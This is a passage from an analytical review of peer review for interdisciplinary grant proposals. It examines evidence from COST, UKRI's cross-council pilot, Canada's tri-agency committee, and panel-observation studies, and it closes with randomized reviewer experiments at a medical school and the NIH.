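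Seeber suggests that this may help because people judge options partly by comparing them with the others in front of them. A physics panel that reads a physics and chemistry proposal among twenty pure physics proposals may see it as a flawed physics proposal. At COST, the average reviewer wrote fewer than two evaluations over the two and a half years, so most had little to compare a proposal with. But COST also matched reviewers more closely to proposals, and no discipline had its own budget to protect. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the study cannot separate their effects.

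It also measured scores, while the Australian study measured funding recommendations. Scores are more sensitive in a sample this small. The sample was about a tenth the size of the Australian study's, so an analysis of awards would have had a standard error roughly three times as large, or about 0.18 if success rates and the spread of interdisciplinarity were similar. A penalty as large as the Australian one (−0.40) would then have been barely detectable.

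Two kinds of proposal can have the same average score but different success rates. Suppose disciplinary and interdisciplinary scores both follow bell curves with an average of 50 points, and the funding threshold is 63. If disciplinary scores have a standard deviation of 10, about 9.7% of them clear the threshold. If interdisciplinary scores have a standard deviation of 8, only about 5.2% do. Seeber concludes that the two kinds of proposal had similar chances of funding at COST, which is reasonable if their scores were also similarly spread.

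The bigger doubt is whether the result applies to research grants. COST funds networks, which exist to connect people who would otherwise work apart, so breadth helps a proposal serve the programme's purpose. Reviewers of a research grant must also judge whether the experiments or fieldwork will succeed, which is harder when a proposal spans several fields. Seeber leaves open whether panel-free review would work as well for individual researchers, small teams or national funders.

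COST shows that a large funder can review interdisciplinary proposals without marking them down. It is less certain that dropping disciplinary panels is the reason, because all five calls used the panel-free system and the disciplinary panels in the comparison belong to other funders with other kinds of grant. A comparison with COST's own earlier proposals would help, since COST adopted the system only a few years before Seeber wrote.

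### Britain's cross-council pilot

UKRI's ordinary grants require applicants to name a lead research council whose field covers at least 51% of the project, so a project split evenly between two councils fits neither. In May 2023 UKRI launched a £65 million pilot for such projects, the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode scheme ("responsive mode" means that researchers choose the topic). Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) followed both funding rounds as they happened, and their *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* is the main evidence on how the pilot worked.

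UKRI first recruited an Interdisciplinary Assessment College. More than 1,300 people applied for about 300 places, and those selected learned how to recognise and score interdisciplinary work. UKRI then divided research into five broad domains, such as biomedicine and the social sciences, and created panels for the ten possible pairs. For example, a project on robots that deliver cancer drugs would fit the pair of biomedicine and engineering.

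Applicants first sent a short outline. Software suggested up to ten college members for each outline, and UKRI staff picked three to review it. In Round 1, the three scored outlines separately, and panel chairs met to settle cases where the scores diverged. From the full applications onwards, the reviewers met as a panel and agreed on each score. Before the full-stage meeting, the three reviewers combined their questions into one list, so applicants did not have to satisfy contradictory demands from different disciplines. Some senior college members, called rovers, sat in on several panels to check that they applied the same standards.

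There were no outside written reviews. Davé and colleagues argue that separate written reviews disadvantage interdisciplinary work because each reviewer sees only part of it. The COST result counts against a strong version of this claim, since COST's reviewers first worked alone and interdisciplinary proposals were not disadvantaged. Perhaps written reviews do little harm when the reviewers are well matched. The EU's FET-Open programme for emerging technologies also started with remote experts, then brought in a second set (Baimpos, Dittel and Borissov, 2020, *Unravelling the panel contribution upon peer review evaluation*).

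Demand for the pilot was very high. After Round 1, UKRI capped the number of outlines each institution could submit, so universities first had to choose which of their researchers could apply.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to universities' internal selection | Not required | 1,060 |
| Outlines submitted | 979 | 576 |
| Outlines assessed | 899 | 535 |
| Full applications submitted | 170 | 98 |
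| Awards | 36 | 32 |
| Awards as share of outlines assessed | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Awards as share of full applications | 21.2% | 32.7% |

The success rate improved in Round 2 partly because universities had already rejected some applications through internal selection. Of the 1,060 applications that entered that selection, 3.0% were successful.

UKRI expected to fund about 36 awards a round however good the applications were, so neither round's success rate shows that the reviewers were harsh. In Round 1, the panels put more proposals in the top two bands than UKRI could pay for. UKRI funded the very best and drew lots among the other 27, of which 18 won. Because only luck separated winners from losers of the same grade, the losers make a fair comparison group. But nine losers are too few to show much about what the grants achieved, and UKRI invited them to apply again in Round 2.

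#### Success by distance between fields

Davé and colleagues give the numbers for each pair of domains. Combining both rounds and grouping the pairs shows whether projects spanning the most distant domains did worse. "Sciences" here includes engineering and biomedicine.

| Fields combined | Outlines assessed | Awards | Share of outlines | Share of full applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains within the sciences | 667 | 31 | 4.6% | 25.0% |
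| Sciences with social sciences or humanities | 664 | 34 | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Social sciences with humanities | 103 | 3 | 2.9% | 20.0% |

Projects that combined the sciences with the social sciences or humanities did about as well as those that stayed within the sciences. The third group had a lower success rate but is too small to support much of a conclusion, and differences as large as those among all ten pairs would often arise by chance.

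UKRI deliberately evened out the success rates, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that the trained panels treated distant combinations fairly. At the outline stage in Round 1, its project board promoted 33 outlines from just below the cut-off to balance the rates between panels, almost a fifth of the 175 it invited to apply in full. It promoted 12 for the same reason in Round 2. The full stage is more informative because Davé and colleagues describe no such promotions there, although each panel could put only a limited number of proposals in the top band. The rates were close at that stage too, which is mildly encouraging, but the pool included proposals that the board had promoted at the outline stage.

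#### Quality of the panels' judgements

Davé and colleagues believe discussion helped panels separate strong proposals from weak ones. Their evidence is that the final scores were more spread out than the averages of the reviewers' initial scores. Some of this is simple arithmetic, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If each reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of $r$, the average of three has a standard deviation of

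$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2r}{3}}$$

With $r=0.4$, that is about $0.77\sigma$. A panel that ignored the discussion and picked one reviewer's score at random would also have produced a wider spread of scores than averaging would, so the extra spread does not show that the panels judged better.

According to the feedback on Round 2 outlines, panels rated 96 as a clear fit to the scheme, meaning that the disciplines were well integrated, the project was designed jointly across them and each would gain from it. Although UKRI had chosen and trained the reviewers to appreciate interdisciplinary research, they rejected 38 of these outlines, or two in five. For 37 of the 38, they had minor or significant concerns about whether the research approach would work.

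This lends only a little support to the idea that interdisciplinary proposals are weaker, because reviewers criticize the methods of many rejected proposals in any discipline, and the pilot had no disciplinary proposals for comparison. In Round 1, about half the outlines fell into the lowest band. Panels told UKRI that many of these merely applied a tool such as AI to another field, without integrating the two or contributing anything to the field the tool came from.

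In both rounds, reviewers whose expertise covered both the sciences and the social sciences or humanities gave lower scores than those with expertise in only one of these areas. Davé and colleagues suspect that experience made the broader reviewers more sceptical of promises to integrate disciplines. If so, a funder that recruits such reviewers may get more reliable judgements, but probably not higher scores.

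The pilot funded projects with a more diverse mix of fields than UKRI's usual routes did. Davé and colleagues measured each project's mix from the fields of earlier publications with similar text. The awards had a Simpson diversity of 0.69 in Round 1 and 0.71 in Round 2, compared with 0.57 for 51 projects that UKRI had funded through its ordinary agreement between councils. But Physics of Life, an earlier programme that specified which fields to combine, scored 0.70, so a funder can evidently get equally diverse projects by asking for a particular combination.

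#### Views of applicants and reviewers

Across the surveys, 90% of responding applicants agreed that the scheme offered opportunities to interdisciplinary research that ordinary processes might disadvantage. UKRI sent the surveys just after each deadline, before anyone knew the outcome, so the answers reflect demand for the scheme but are little evidence of whether its decisions were fair. The interviews took place later, but 16 of the 22 applicants interviewed had won funding.

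The college members were even more enthusiastic. In the last survey, 92% agreed that the college would ensure fair assessment across disciplinary boundaries, although they were rating a system they operated themselves. Only 8 of 15 chairs and 5 of 13 rovers agreed that the full panel meetings in Round 2 were better at finding strong outlines than the chairs' meetings in Round 1. Most of the others were neutral.

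The main complaints were about feedback and time. Some applicants called the standard comments on outlines "generic" or "useless", though many accepted that UKRI could not write individual comments on hundreds of outlines. Many also said the two-year limit on grants was too short to build a new collaboration. This fits the start-up time of at least two years that Gleed and Marchant cited.

The research councils told Davé and colleagues that the councils' ordinary schemes would not have funded quite a few of the winning projects. Their view is useful because they know those schemes, but they never put the proposals through their own review. Of 782 applicants asked what they would have done without the pilot, 32% said they would have reworked the proposal for another responsive-mode scheme at UKRI, and 23% said they would have waited for another opportunity.

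#### Cost and delay

Davé and colleagues give no figure for running costs, but the number of reviews gives some idea of the effort. Three reviewers assessed every outline and full application, so Round 1 needed about 3,200 reviews, or 89 per award. The caps reduced this to about 59 per award in Round 2, not counting universities' own selection work. UKRI staff said the team was under-resourced in Round 1, especially in the first six months, because it had to design the process, run it and help evaluate it at the same time.

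The first round took 13 months from launch to awards. The second opened in September 2024. Davé and colleagues say UKRI announced the awards in January 2026, while UKRI gives March, so the wait was 16 to 18 months, which is long for a project that may last only two years. UKRI has now closed the scheme and asked a working group to recommend which parts to use elsewhere.

### Canada's shared committee

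Canada has separate federal agencies for the social sciences and humanities (SSHRC), health (CIHR), and natural sciences and engineering (NSERC). Since 2021 they have shared a committee for interdisciplinary proposals, which began as a pilot. According to CIHR's *Tri-Agency Interdisciplinary Peer Review Committee*, applicants can choose this committee if their project covers at least two of the three agencies' areas. The agencies recruit reviewers to suit the applications they receive. The committee counts multidisciplinary work as interdisciplinary, whereas the British pilot excluded it.

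The committee replaces the disciplinary reviewers, but applicants must still submit to the agency that covers the dominant part of their project. That agency makes the funding decision under its own rules and pays for the grant from its own budget.

In 2024–25 the committee had 55 members and reviewed 193 applications, of which the agencies funded 64, according to SSHRC's *Tri-Agency Interdisciplinary Peer Review Committee announces its fourth-year results*. The funded projects range from "Painting music with robot swarms" to a study of the language in German children's books. The success rates differ greatly between programmes:

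| Programme | Reviewed | Funded | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSHRC Insight Grants | 38 | 15 | 39% | 26–55% |
| SSHRC Insight Development Grants | 41 | 23 | 56% | 41–70% |
| CIHR Project Grants | 77 | 15 | 19% | 12–30% |
| NSERC Discovery Horizons | 37 | 11 | 30% | 17–46% |
| All programmes | 193 | 64 | 33% | |

SSHRC as a whole funded 38 of 79 applications (48%), while CIHR funded 15 of 77 (19%). One committee reviewed both sets, so the difference is probably due more to the agencies' budgets and the demand for their grants than to the committee's judgments. The applications may also have differed in quality.

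In Canada, an advice column in University Affairs, *The New Frontiers in Research Fund*, repeats a rumour heard "through grapevines" that the committee's success rates are lower than those of the ordinary committees, but gives no figures. SSHRC's announcement omits the ordinary committees' rates, so it neither confirms nor refutes the rumour.

Even with those rates for comparison, one year of data could prove little, as the intervals in the table show. An ordinary rate at CIHR between 12% and 30% would be statistically compatible with the committee's 19%. If CIHR's ordinary rate were 20% and the committee's applicants faced a penalty as large as the one in Australia, their success rate would be about 14%. At 77 applications a year, it would take nearly five years of data to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The agencies could pool the committee's results since 2021 and compare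 them with ordinary results programme by programme, because the overall 33% combines programmes with very different success rates.

### The European Research Council and Finland

The ERC would be a good place to compare cross-panel proposals with others, because it ranks both in the same panel and asks applicants to name any second panel. Science|Business reports only overall success rates, which fell from 14.8% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025 for starting grants and from 14.5% to 11.2% for consolidator grants, which go to more experienced researchers. A typical panel handles 50 to 150 proposals. At the 2025 starting-grant rate, a panel with 150 would fund about 18, so a cross-panel proposal would have to beat more than 130 others, most of them probably closer to the panel's core interests.

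In 2004 international evaluators urged the Academy of Finland, now the Research Council of Finland, to encourage more interdisciplinary research, and the Academy commissioned a study. In *Promoting Interdisciplinary Research*, Bruun, Hukkinen and colleagues (2005) analysed proposals for the Academy's general research grants from 1997, 2000 and 2004, surveyed researchers and interviewed the officials who handled the applications. They found that interdisciplinary research was already common among the projects the Academy funded.

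The Academy's president, Raimo Väyrynen, wrote in the preface that the results showed no deep flaws in its evaluation system, "to our great relief". The summary by Bruun and colleagues, however, describes deficiencies in the entire procedure for assessing proposals. The two statements are compatible if the procedure was clumsy but not badly unfair. The large share of interdisciplinary projects among those funded does not rule out serious unfairness, because their share among rejected proposals could have been even larger. Väyrynen thought panels were only a partial remedy for reviewers who judge a proposal from their own discipline.

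### Self-selection and separate budgets

Special committees make success rates harder to interpret because applicants choose whether to use them. For example, an agency with ordinary panels might receive 100 interdisciplinary proposals, of which 40 are strong and have a 30% chance each, and 60 are weaker and have a 10% chance each. On average, 18 would succeed. If the agency then opened a special committee that judged exactly as the panels do, and all the strong applicants chose it, its success rate would be 30%, and the rate for interdisciplinary proposals left in the ordinary panels would fall to 10%. The committee would look much fairer, although no proposal's chances had changed.

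The mix of applicants can also lower a committee's success rate. The sociologist who wrote to University Affairs was tired of rejections from both SSHRC and CIHR. If researchers like this are the most likely to try a special committee, some will bring excellent projects that disciplinary reviewers misunderstood, and others will bring projects with real weaknesses. The weaker projects could explain a low success rate, so the Canadian rumour, even if true, would not show that the committee is hostile to interdisciplinary work.

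At FWO, the research funder in Flanders, applicants choose whether to submit to the interdisciplinary panel. FWO gives these proposals three external reviews instead of two and bases 20% of the score on interdisciplinarity. Any difference in success rates between this panel and FWO's others could therefore come from the applicants, the extra review or the scoring.

A separate budget can set the success rate before anyone reads a proposal. If an agency gives every panel enough money to fund 20% of its applications, an interdisciplinary panel with 50 applications will fund ten. A perceptive panel might choose eight of the ten best applications, while a panel choosing at random would pick two of them on average, but both would have a 20% success rate. An agency could therefore eliminate the gap in success rates while funding worse projects than before.

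Quotas may still be a good idea. If disciplinary panels consistently undervalue interdisciplinary work, reserving money for it ensures that some gets funded, and the best of it may well be better than the disciplinary projects it displaces. But the case for a quota then depends on what the projects achieve.

To find out whether the type of review matters, an agency could send the same mix of interdisciplinary and disciplinary proposals to both a disciplinary panel and reviewers matched to each proposal. Each group would rank all the proposals as if they were competing for one budget. If the interdisciplinary proposals ranked higher with the matched reviewers, neither self-selection nor a quota could explain the difference. COST put all its proposals in a single pool and used matched reviewers, but no disciplinary panel ranked the same proposals.

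## What observers saw inside review panels

A few researchers have sat in on panel meetings or interviewed the members afterwards. Kristin Oxley has done this most extensively, observing panels at a wide variety of funders. In *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) concluded that reviewers' individual assessments of interdisciplinary proposals cover only part of the project and tend to favour work that resembles the reviewer's own, which is known as cognitive particularism. The panel meeting can reinforce both tendencies.

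### Oxley's observations

In *Hvordan jobber fageksperter med vurdering av søknader*, a talk for Norwegian research administrators, Oxley (2026) says the work covered 81 panels in nine funding calls and 94 interviews with experts. Those totals are for three papers, only one of which is about interdisciplinarity. The funders were the Research Council of Norway, the Nordic funder NordForsk, the Norwegian foundation Stiftelsen Dam, and several EU agencies and research partnerships.

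Before the meetings, reviewers mostly graded the parts of a proposal in their own field and gave little credit for its potential as a whole or for what it might do for other fields. One NordForsk panellist, whose application lay half in an unfamiliar domain, was "hesitant to put a maximum mark on it" and chose a score in between. Another reviewer believed that none of the large interdisciplinary projects in FRIPRO, the Research Council of Norway's open competition, had won. This reviewer didn't know whether the reviewers or the projects were at fault, but admitted, "I couldn't find them interesting". Adding a panellist who knows the unfamiliar domain could help the first reviewer but wouldn't address the second reviewer's lack of interest.

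A FRIPRO social science panel discussed a COVID project with scores from 4 to 6 on a scale that ends at 7. One panellist thought the science was stronger than the social science. This panellist also said that COVID research already had plenty of money, so it seemed unreasonable for a social science panel to fund the project, and had given it a 4 on every criterion mainly for that reason. After listening, a colleague who had given it all sixes decided that it read like "a science project in a social science wrapper", said the scores should reflect that, and asked why it hadn't gone to a science panel.

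The social science may have been thin. But the first panellist was also using a quality score to decide which panel should pay, and nobody in the exchange disputed that the research would work.

Oxley suggests two ways that discussion makes matters worse. One is anchoring, where the panel starts from the existing scores and stays close to them. A FRIPRO interviewee said people would often tell the panel to disregard their marks because the topic was outside their area, but the panel would still look for some sort of average. The other is group polarisation, where discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. The COVID case is weak evidence for polarisation, because the panellist who gave way to another may have been persuaded in the ordinary way. Demonstrating polarisation would require scores from before and after discussion for many proposals, both interdisciplinary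 and disciplinary.

Discussion also corrects mistakes. Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, argues that a panel can do better than an average of separate reviews, partly because reviewers prepare more carefully when they have to defend their scores in front of colleagues. One interviewee woke at four in the morning and went through all the grades again. In another FRIPRO meeting, a panellist realised that a score of 4 rested on a plain error and offered to raise it to 6. Such corrections require someone who knows enough to spot the mistake, and a panel from one field may have nobody with that knowledge for half of an interdisciplinary proposal.

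Judging interdisciplinary proposals also takes time. In one NordForsk meeting, a panellist who wanted to speed up offered to cut a 6 for interdisciplinarity to a 4 because the proposal had been hard to follow. The others agreed that it was messy, and the panel limited the overall grade to 4 as well. The panellist then moved on, pleased with the pace. The call had a separate criterion for interdisciplinarity, but the panel still marked down a proposal it didn't have the patience to work out.

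Another NordForsk panel considered a proposal more carefully. The external reviewers had severely criticised its scientific quality, and one panellist thought a 5 was fair given their reports. A second thought the proposal excellent and proposed a 7, arguing that the applicants had less room for disciplinary detail because they had used their limited space to explain how the fields fitted together. A third agreed that the external reviewers had marked it down for being radically interdisciplinary, and the panel settled on a little over 6. A FRIPRO panellist unsuccessfully made much the same argument for the only highly interdisciplinary proposal in a batch. A colleague replied that the panel had to reach consensus and that, given its composition, the score could not go above 5.

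Based on cases like these, Oxley advises funders to use a separate criterion for interdisciplinarity, choose panellists with varied expertise and experience of interdisciplinary work, and create separate competitions for the most radical projects. The cases are consistent with this advice but don't test it, because NordForsk and FRIPRO differ in their aims and applicants as well as in how they organise review. The better outcome at NordForsk could therefore have other causes.

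Oxley also had a professional connection to some of the panels, having worked at the Research Council of Norway for 14 years and at NordForsk before that, according to a University of Oslo seminar notice (2024). This probably explains the unusual access. It may also have made some panellists more guarded, though several of the remarks above are candid.

### Deference between disciplines

The best-known earlier account comes from American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. For *Beyond blind faith*, Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006) conducted 81 interviews about 12 panels in five competitions. They spoke to 49 panellists, some twice, and to panel chairs and program officers, usually within days or weeks of the meeting. The panels mixed disciplines, and the organisers chose members partly for their appreciation of interdisciplinary work. Almost all the proposals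 came from one home discipline and borrowed from others, so they were less radical than some of those Oxley saw.

Panellists wanted breadth and originality, but also depth and rigour. They admired proposals that were relevant to several fields, and disliked ones that were "fast and loose" or whose applicants had picked up another field's vocabulary without learning to use its methods. A China specialist described judging in two stages. Specialists first had to confirm that a project met the needs of its own discipline, and only then would this panellist ask whether it was useful to anybody else, so under this rule breadth could not make up for a specialist's rejection.

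An art historian described the problem facing students whose teachers have encouraged them to combine fields. Traditional art historians dismiss these students as closet anthropologists, while anthropologists don't take them seriously because their framework comes from art history.

During the meetings, panellists followed unwritten rules. They deferred to whoever had expertise on a topic and treated each discipline as the authority on its own proposals. One historian, for example, wanted to dispute a colleague's view of some proposals but gave way on hearing that there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian. Panellists also judged methods by the standards of the applicant's field, so an anthropologist would not demand self-reflection from a political scientist. Breaking these rules was the most common source of conflict. Every panellist Lamont and colleagues interviewed believed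 the panel had found the most deserving proposals.

Many panellists said they were harder on proposals from their own discipline, because they could see the flaws, and more generous to proposals they could not judge. One chair said that the more Middle East specialists sat on a panel, the fewer Middle East proposals got through. So deference did not lead panellists to favour their own fields. This seems to contradict cognitive particularism, and Oxley acknowledges that studies of it conflict.

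Part of the answer may be that reviewers react differently to unfamiliar material. Vallée-Tourangeau, Wheelock and colleagues (2022), in *Peer reviewers’ dilemmas*, asked 16 reviewers for the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, to think aloud as they went back through applications they had recently assessed. The reviewers faced five dilemmas, including whether to comment on matters outside their expertise, and resolved them in individual and sometimes opposite ways. The historian in a mixed panel who gives a distant field the benefit of the doubt is responding to ignorance, and so is the NordForsk reviewer who withholds top marks. The setting may matter too. If reviewers judge by comparison, as Seeber suggests, an interdisciplinary proposal will stand out more in a disciplinary panel than in a mixed one.

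Where panellists lacked expertise, they also relied on taste. One supported a project on dance out of a love of dance, and another backed a study of songbirds after a trip spent watching them. Panellists' generosity also depended on how well their own field was doing. Historians, whose field won many awards, could be hard on history proposals, while colleagues described two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy proposals win. An interdisciplinary proposal may therefore do well or badly for reasons unrelated to its quality, and it is hard to predict which.

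A funder can also do without specialists at the final stage. Rons (2013), in *Interdisciplinary Research Collaborations*, describes a programme at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in which the research council's board judged all the applications itself. Each board member had an overview of a broad area, such as the natural sciences, and of the university's teams in it. The board funded 23 of 61 applications between 2002 and 2009. Rons, who worked in the university's own research office, which carried out the evaluation, judged the programme successful at selecting real collaborations. A national funder would struggle to copy the method because its panellists cannot know most applicants' past work as well as a university board knows its own staff's.

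### How a proposal loses marks

These accounts suggest how a disciplinary panel could mark down a good interdisciplinary proposal without anyone intending to. The study of fishing quotas mentioned earlier, for example, might go to an ecology panel that has added one economist.

First, each reviewer can judge only part of an interdisciplinary proposal well. Suppose an ecologist thinks the ecology deserves a 7 and an economist thinks the same of the economics, but each is unsure about the other half and so gives the whole project a 5. The project averages 5, whereas a pure ecology project of the same quality could get 7s from ecologists.

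The weakest part of a proposal also sets its score. If the panel defers to each expert in their own field, a project that spans two fields needs approval from both experts. For example, if each expert approves 70% of proposals and their verdicts are independent, 49% of projects that need two approvals pass, compared with 70% of those that need one. Real verdicts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the difference would probably be smaller.

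Panels' attention to faults makes this worse, because two sets of experts inspecting one project have more places to find a fault. Oxley (2025), in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, drew on 75 panels and 82 interviews and found that panellists gave more weight to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and that discussion tended to strengthen the habit. Some funders' instructions aggravated it by equating a top score with a faultless proposal, as did low success rates, which led panellists to see their job as rejecting applications.

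Reviewers can also mark a proposal down more than once for the same fault. A panel on converging technologies noticed this only when one expert asked whether a colleague was giving a proposal a low impact score because it was going to fail on another criterion anyway. The colleague felt bad about this "double penalization" and offered to raise the score to 6. A third expert admitted to probably having deducted impact points because they disliked the science.

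Reviewers may also overlook how the fields connect. The ecologist checks the model of the fish stock and the economist checks the model of the fleets, but perhaps neither checks the equations that link them. As Bammer argued, disciplinary reviewers may not be equipped to do so. When no one checks, applicants get no credit for integrating the fields brilliantly and may not be penalized for doing it poorly or ignoring it. A NordForsk interviewee thought that without a separate criterion, the scientific experts would have praised a great project and not cared whether it was interdisciplinary.

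Finally, the proposal may have no champion. When most applications fail, a project that every panellist finds acceptable will usually lose to one that a panellist strongly supports. Small Pond Science's *Lessons from serving on NSF panels* (2017), a panellist's advice to applicants, says that proposals rank highly when at least one panellist thinks they are really great and wants them funded. Members who don't know a subject tend to defer to whoever is presenting the application. In the Australian interview study *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’*, members of a basic-science panel who felt unqualified to judge a grant said so emphatically and deferred to its spokesperson. If the quota study's spokesperson is an ecologist who finds the ecology sound but routine, the economist would have to argue for the proposal, and the panel may regard the economist as an authority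 on only half of it.

Disciplinary proposals also suffer when reviewers look for faults or no panelist champions them. These problems can explain a gap in success rates only if they hurt interdisciplinary proposals more. That is plausible, but nobody observing panels has measured it. No observer had a second panel of a different kind judge the same proposals, so nobody knows whether a science panel would have funded the COVID project. Studies that assign reviewers at random can isolate the effect of expertise, but they can't capture everything that happens in a meeting.

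Pier (2017) cites a 2010 review that found only five empirical studies of how panels reach their judgements. Confidentiality is a large part of the reason there are so few. The NSF's social science division gave Lamont and colleagues permission to study its disciplinary panels, which they could have compared directly with the mixed panels, but the agency's lawyers refused, citing the Privacy Act.

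Applicants see even less of a panel's work than observers do. *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations* is an account by applicants who submitted a proposal on AI in education to a Norwegian call for AI research centres in 2024–25. Unhappy with vague feedback, they looked up the backgrounds of everyone on the call's panels and found mostly AI experts from science and engineering. These backgrounds give some reason to suspect a poor match between panel and proposal, but they don't show how the panel treated the proposal.

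### Explicit criteria in a Dutch reassessment

If panels neglect integration because nobody asks about it, a funder could ask them to assess it, but choosing the criteria would be difficult because even specialists disagree. Rons cites Laudel and Origgi on a journal issue about assessing interdisciplinary research, in which the studies used widely varying criteria.

Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues (2024), in *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, wrote a list of questions and tried it with a real committee. They started from a published collection of 40 criteria and refined their list by interviewing nine researchers who had won interdisciplinary grants from NWO, the Dutch research council. These researchers persuaded them to add a question about whether the applicant's institution supports interdisciplinary work, and to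 drop one about flexible plans because, they said, projects change course in any discipline.

The final list had 12 questions in three groups:

- **Integration:** for example, whether the disciplines interact or merely work in parallel, whether the research question justifies this choice of disciplines, and whether the plan allows extra time for them to learn from each other.
- **Feasibility:** for example, whether the team has experience of interdisciplinary work and how the applicant handles tensions between colleagues.
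- **Scientific impact:** whether the results could change the contributing disciplines or create something new by combining them.

Schölvinck and colleagues then invited the 12 members of a committee that had judged interdisciplinary proposals in 2018 to reassess four of them. Seven took part in a 90-minute online session. The original chair presided, and the group spent about 12 minutes on each proposal. They had the 12 questions, as well as maps and an index showing how widely each proposal's references spread across fields.

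The questions improved the discussion, according to Schölvinck and colleagues, because they brought out what each member meant by interdisciplinary research. Committee members liked having criteria without scores, which avoided false precision. But they found the list long and did not see how such a discussion would lead to a funding decision. They also wanted to weigh heavily how well a team would work together, but doubted that they could judge this from a proposal or an interview. Applicants asked on a form how they handle conflict will write what they think the committee wants to hear.

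The bibliometric indicators were less useful, though one of them, the Stirling index of diversity, had some predictive power. Across 24 funded projects, the index for the fields of the works cited in a proposal had a correlation of 0.75 with the same index for the papers the project later produced. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.89. The index also predicts only how diverse the papers will be, and a committee mainly needs to know whether they will be good.

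The reviewers didn't know how to interpret the numbers. One asked what it meant for a proposal to score half as much as the highest, which was 0.31. Neither the index nor the maps could distinguish a project that combined concepts from one that combined methods, and the maps left out books and conference papers, which matter a lot in some fields. Members also feared that applicants would pad their reference lists to raise their scores. The index generally agreed with the committee's own impression, and when it did, members learned little from it. Dutch attitudes may also have counted against the index, since NWO had been discouraging the use of such metrics in the years between the two meetings.

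Schölvinck and colleagues recommend using the questions to open a discussion, perhaps in the calibration meetings that NWO committees already hold before they assess proposals. All four proposals in their session had already won grants, and the members knew that nothing depended on the outcome. The session therefore could not show whether the questions would have changed a committee's decision to reject a good proposal, or would raise the success rate of interdisciplinary research. Schölvinck and colleagues suggest trying the questions next in a live funding round.

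## Experiments and models of how reviewers' expertise affects scores

Funders usually pick reviewers to suit each proposal, so an observer can't tell whether a low score is due to the reviewer's background or to the proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, solved this problem by assigning reviewers at random in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, the opposite of what many interdisciplinary researchers would expect.

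### Random assignment at a medical school

The competition was for research ideas on endocrine-related disease. It drew 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages, and the best 12 won $2,500 each. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each evaluator read 15 randomly assigned proposals and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

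Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between each evaluator and each proposal by comparing the keywords on the evaluator's own papers with those on the proposal. A librarian had tagged the proposals with the standard keywords of PubMed, a database of medical research. The researchers then ranked all the evaluator-proposal pairs from the closest match (1%) to the most distant (100%). Each proposal had about 14 evaluators, so the researchers could compare the scores that near and distant evaluators gave to the same proposal.

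Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On the keyword measure, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest ones (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.5). That difference is a third of the standard deviation of all scores (2.6).

Researchers who have never published on a disease should share fewer keywords with proposals about it, but the two measures have a correlation of 0.00. Shared keywords therefore don't simply measure knowledge of the disease, so it helps that both measures give the same result.

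Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores because they notice more faults. Anyone in medicine can see why a cure would be valuable, but it takes a specialist to see that the proposed experiment would fail. Scores fell in a straight line as proposals got closer to the evaluator's own field. If evaluators had been marking down competitors instead, scores should have dropped sharply for the closest proposals. The explanation also fits what panellists told Lamont and colleagues about being harder on their own disciplines. It is still an inference from the pattern of scores, since Boudreau and colleagues did not count the faults each evaluator found.

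If this result applied everywhere, a disciplinary panel would score a proposal that lay half outside its field slightly too high. The result counts against the idea that outsiders mark interdisciplinary work down because they don't know the subject.

The experiment shows that unfamiliarity does not always lower scores, but its results may not apply to reviewers from a truly different discipline, because it included none. All the evaluators were medical researchers, and Boudreau and colleagues compare the distances between them to those between subfields of one science. A cell biologist who knows little about diabetes can still recognise a sound experiment. A computer scientist reading a philosophy proposal may not know what a good argument in ethics looks like, and might respond by withholding high marks, as one of Oxley's NordForsk reviewers did.

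### The penalty for new combinations

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty, which they defined as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for other characteristics. The drop was mainly among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, small increases in novelty raised the score.

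This measure is closer to interdisciplinarity than the evaluator's distance is, because a proposal that joins two fields for the first time will contain many new pairs. If reviewers penalize the combination itself, finding reviewers who know both fields may not help. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the novelty penalty depended on the evaluator's distance from the proposal, but they could easily have missed a large interaction, since their estimate was −0.38 points with a standard error of 1.06.

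The evidence on novelty is much weaker than the evidence on distance. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the topic, the author's publications and several features of the text. They had this information for only 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 49 proposals with 14 evaluators each, and the adjustment for topic alone used a separate variable for each of many keywords.

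Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments left out little, because they explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate variable for every proposal would have. But with so many adjustments and 49 proposals, that could also happen because the adjustments nearly identify each proposal. The raw correlation between novelty and score was −0.03. They also accept that very novel proposals may really have worse prospects on average.

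### Knowledge and bias at the National Institutes of Health

The medical school experiment had no independent measure of which proposals were good, so it could not show directly whether near or distant evaluators judged better. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied that question at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area.

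An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, sets out the reasoning in a small model. Let $Q$ be an application's true quality and $U$ the value of spending the money on something else. An impartial reviewer recommends an application if its expected quality is above $U$. A reviewer who gets some personal benefit $B$ from seeing work in the same area funded recommends it if

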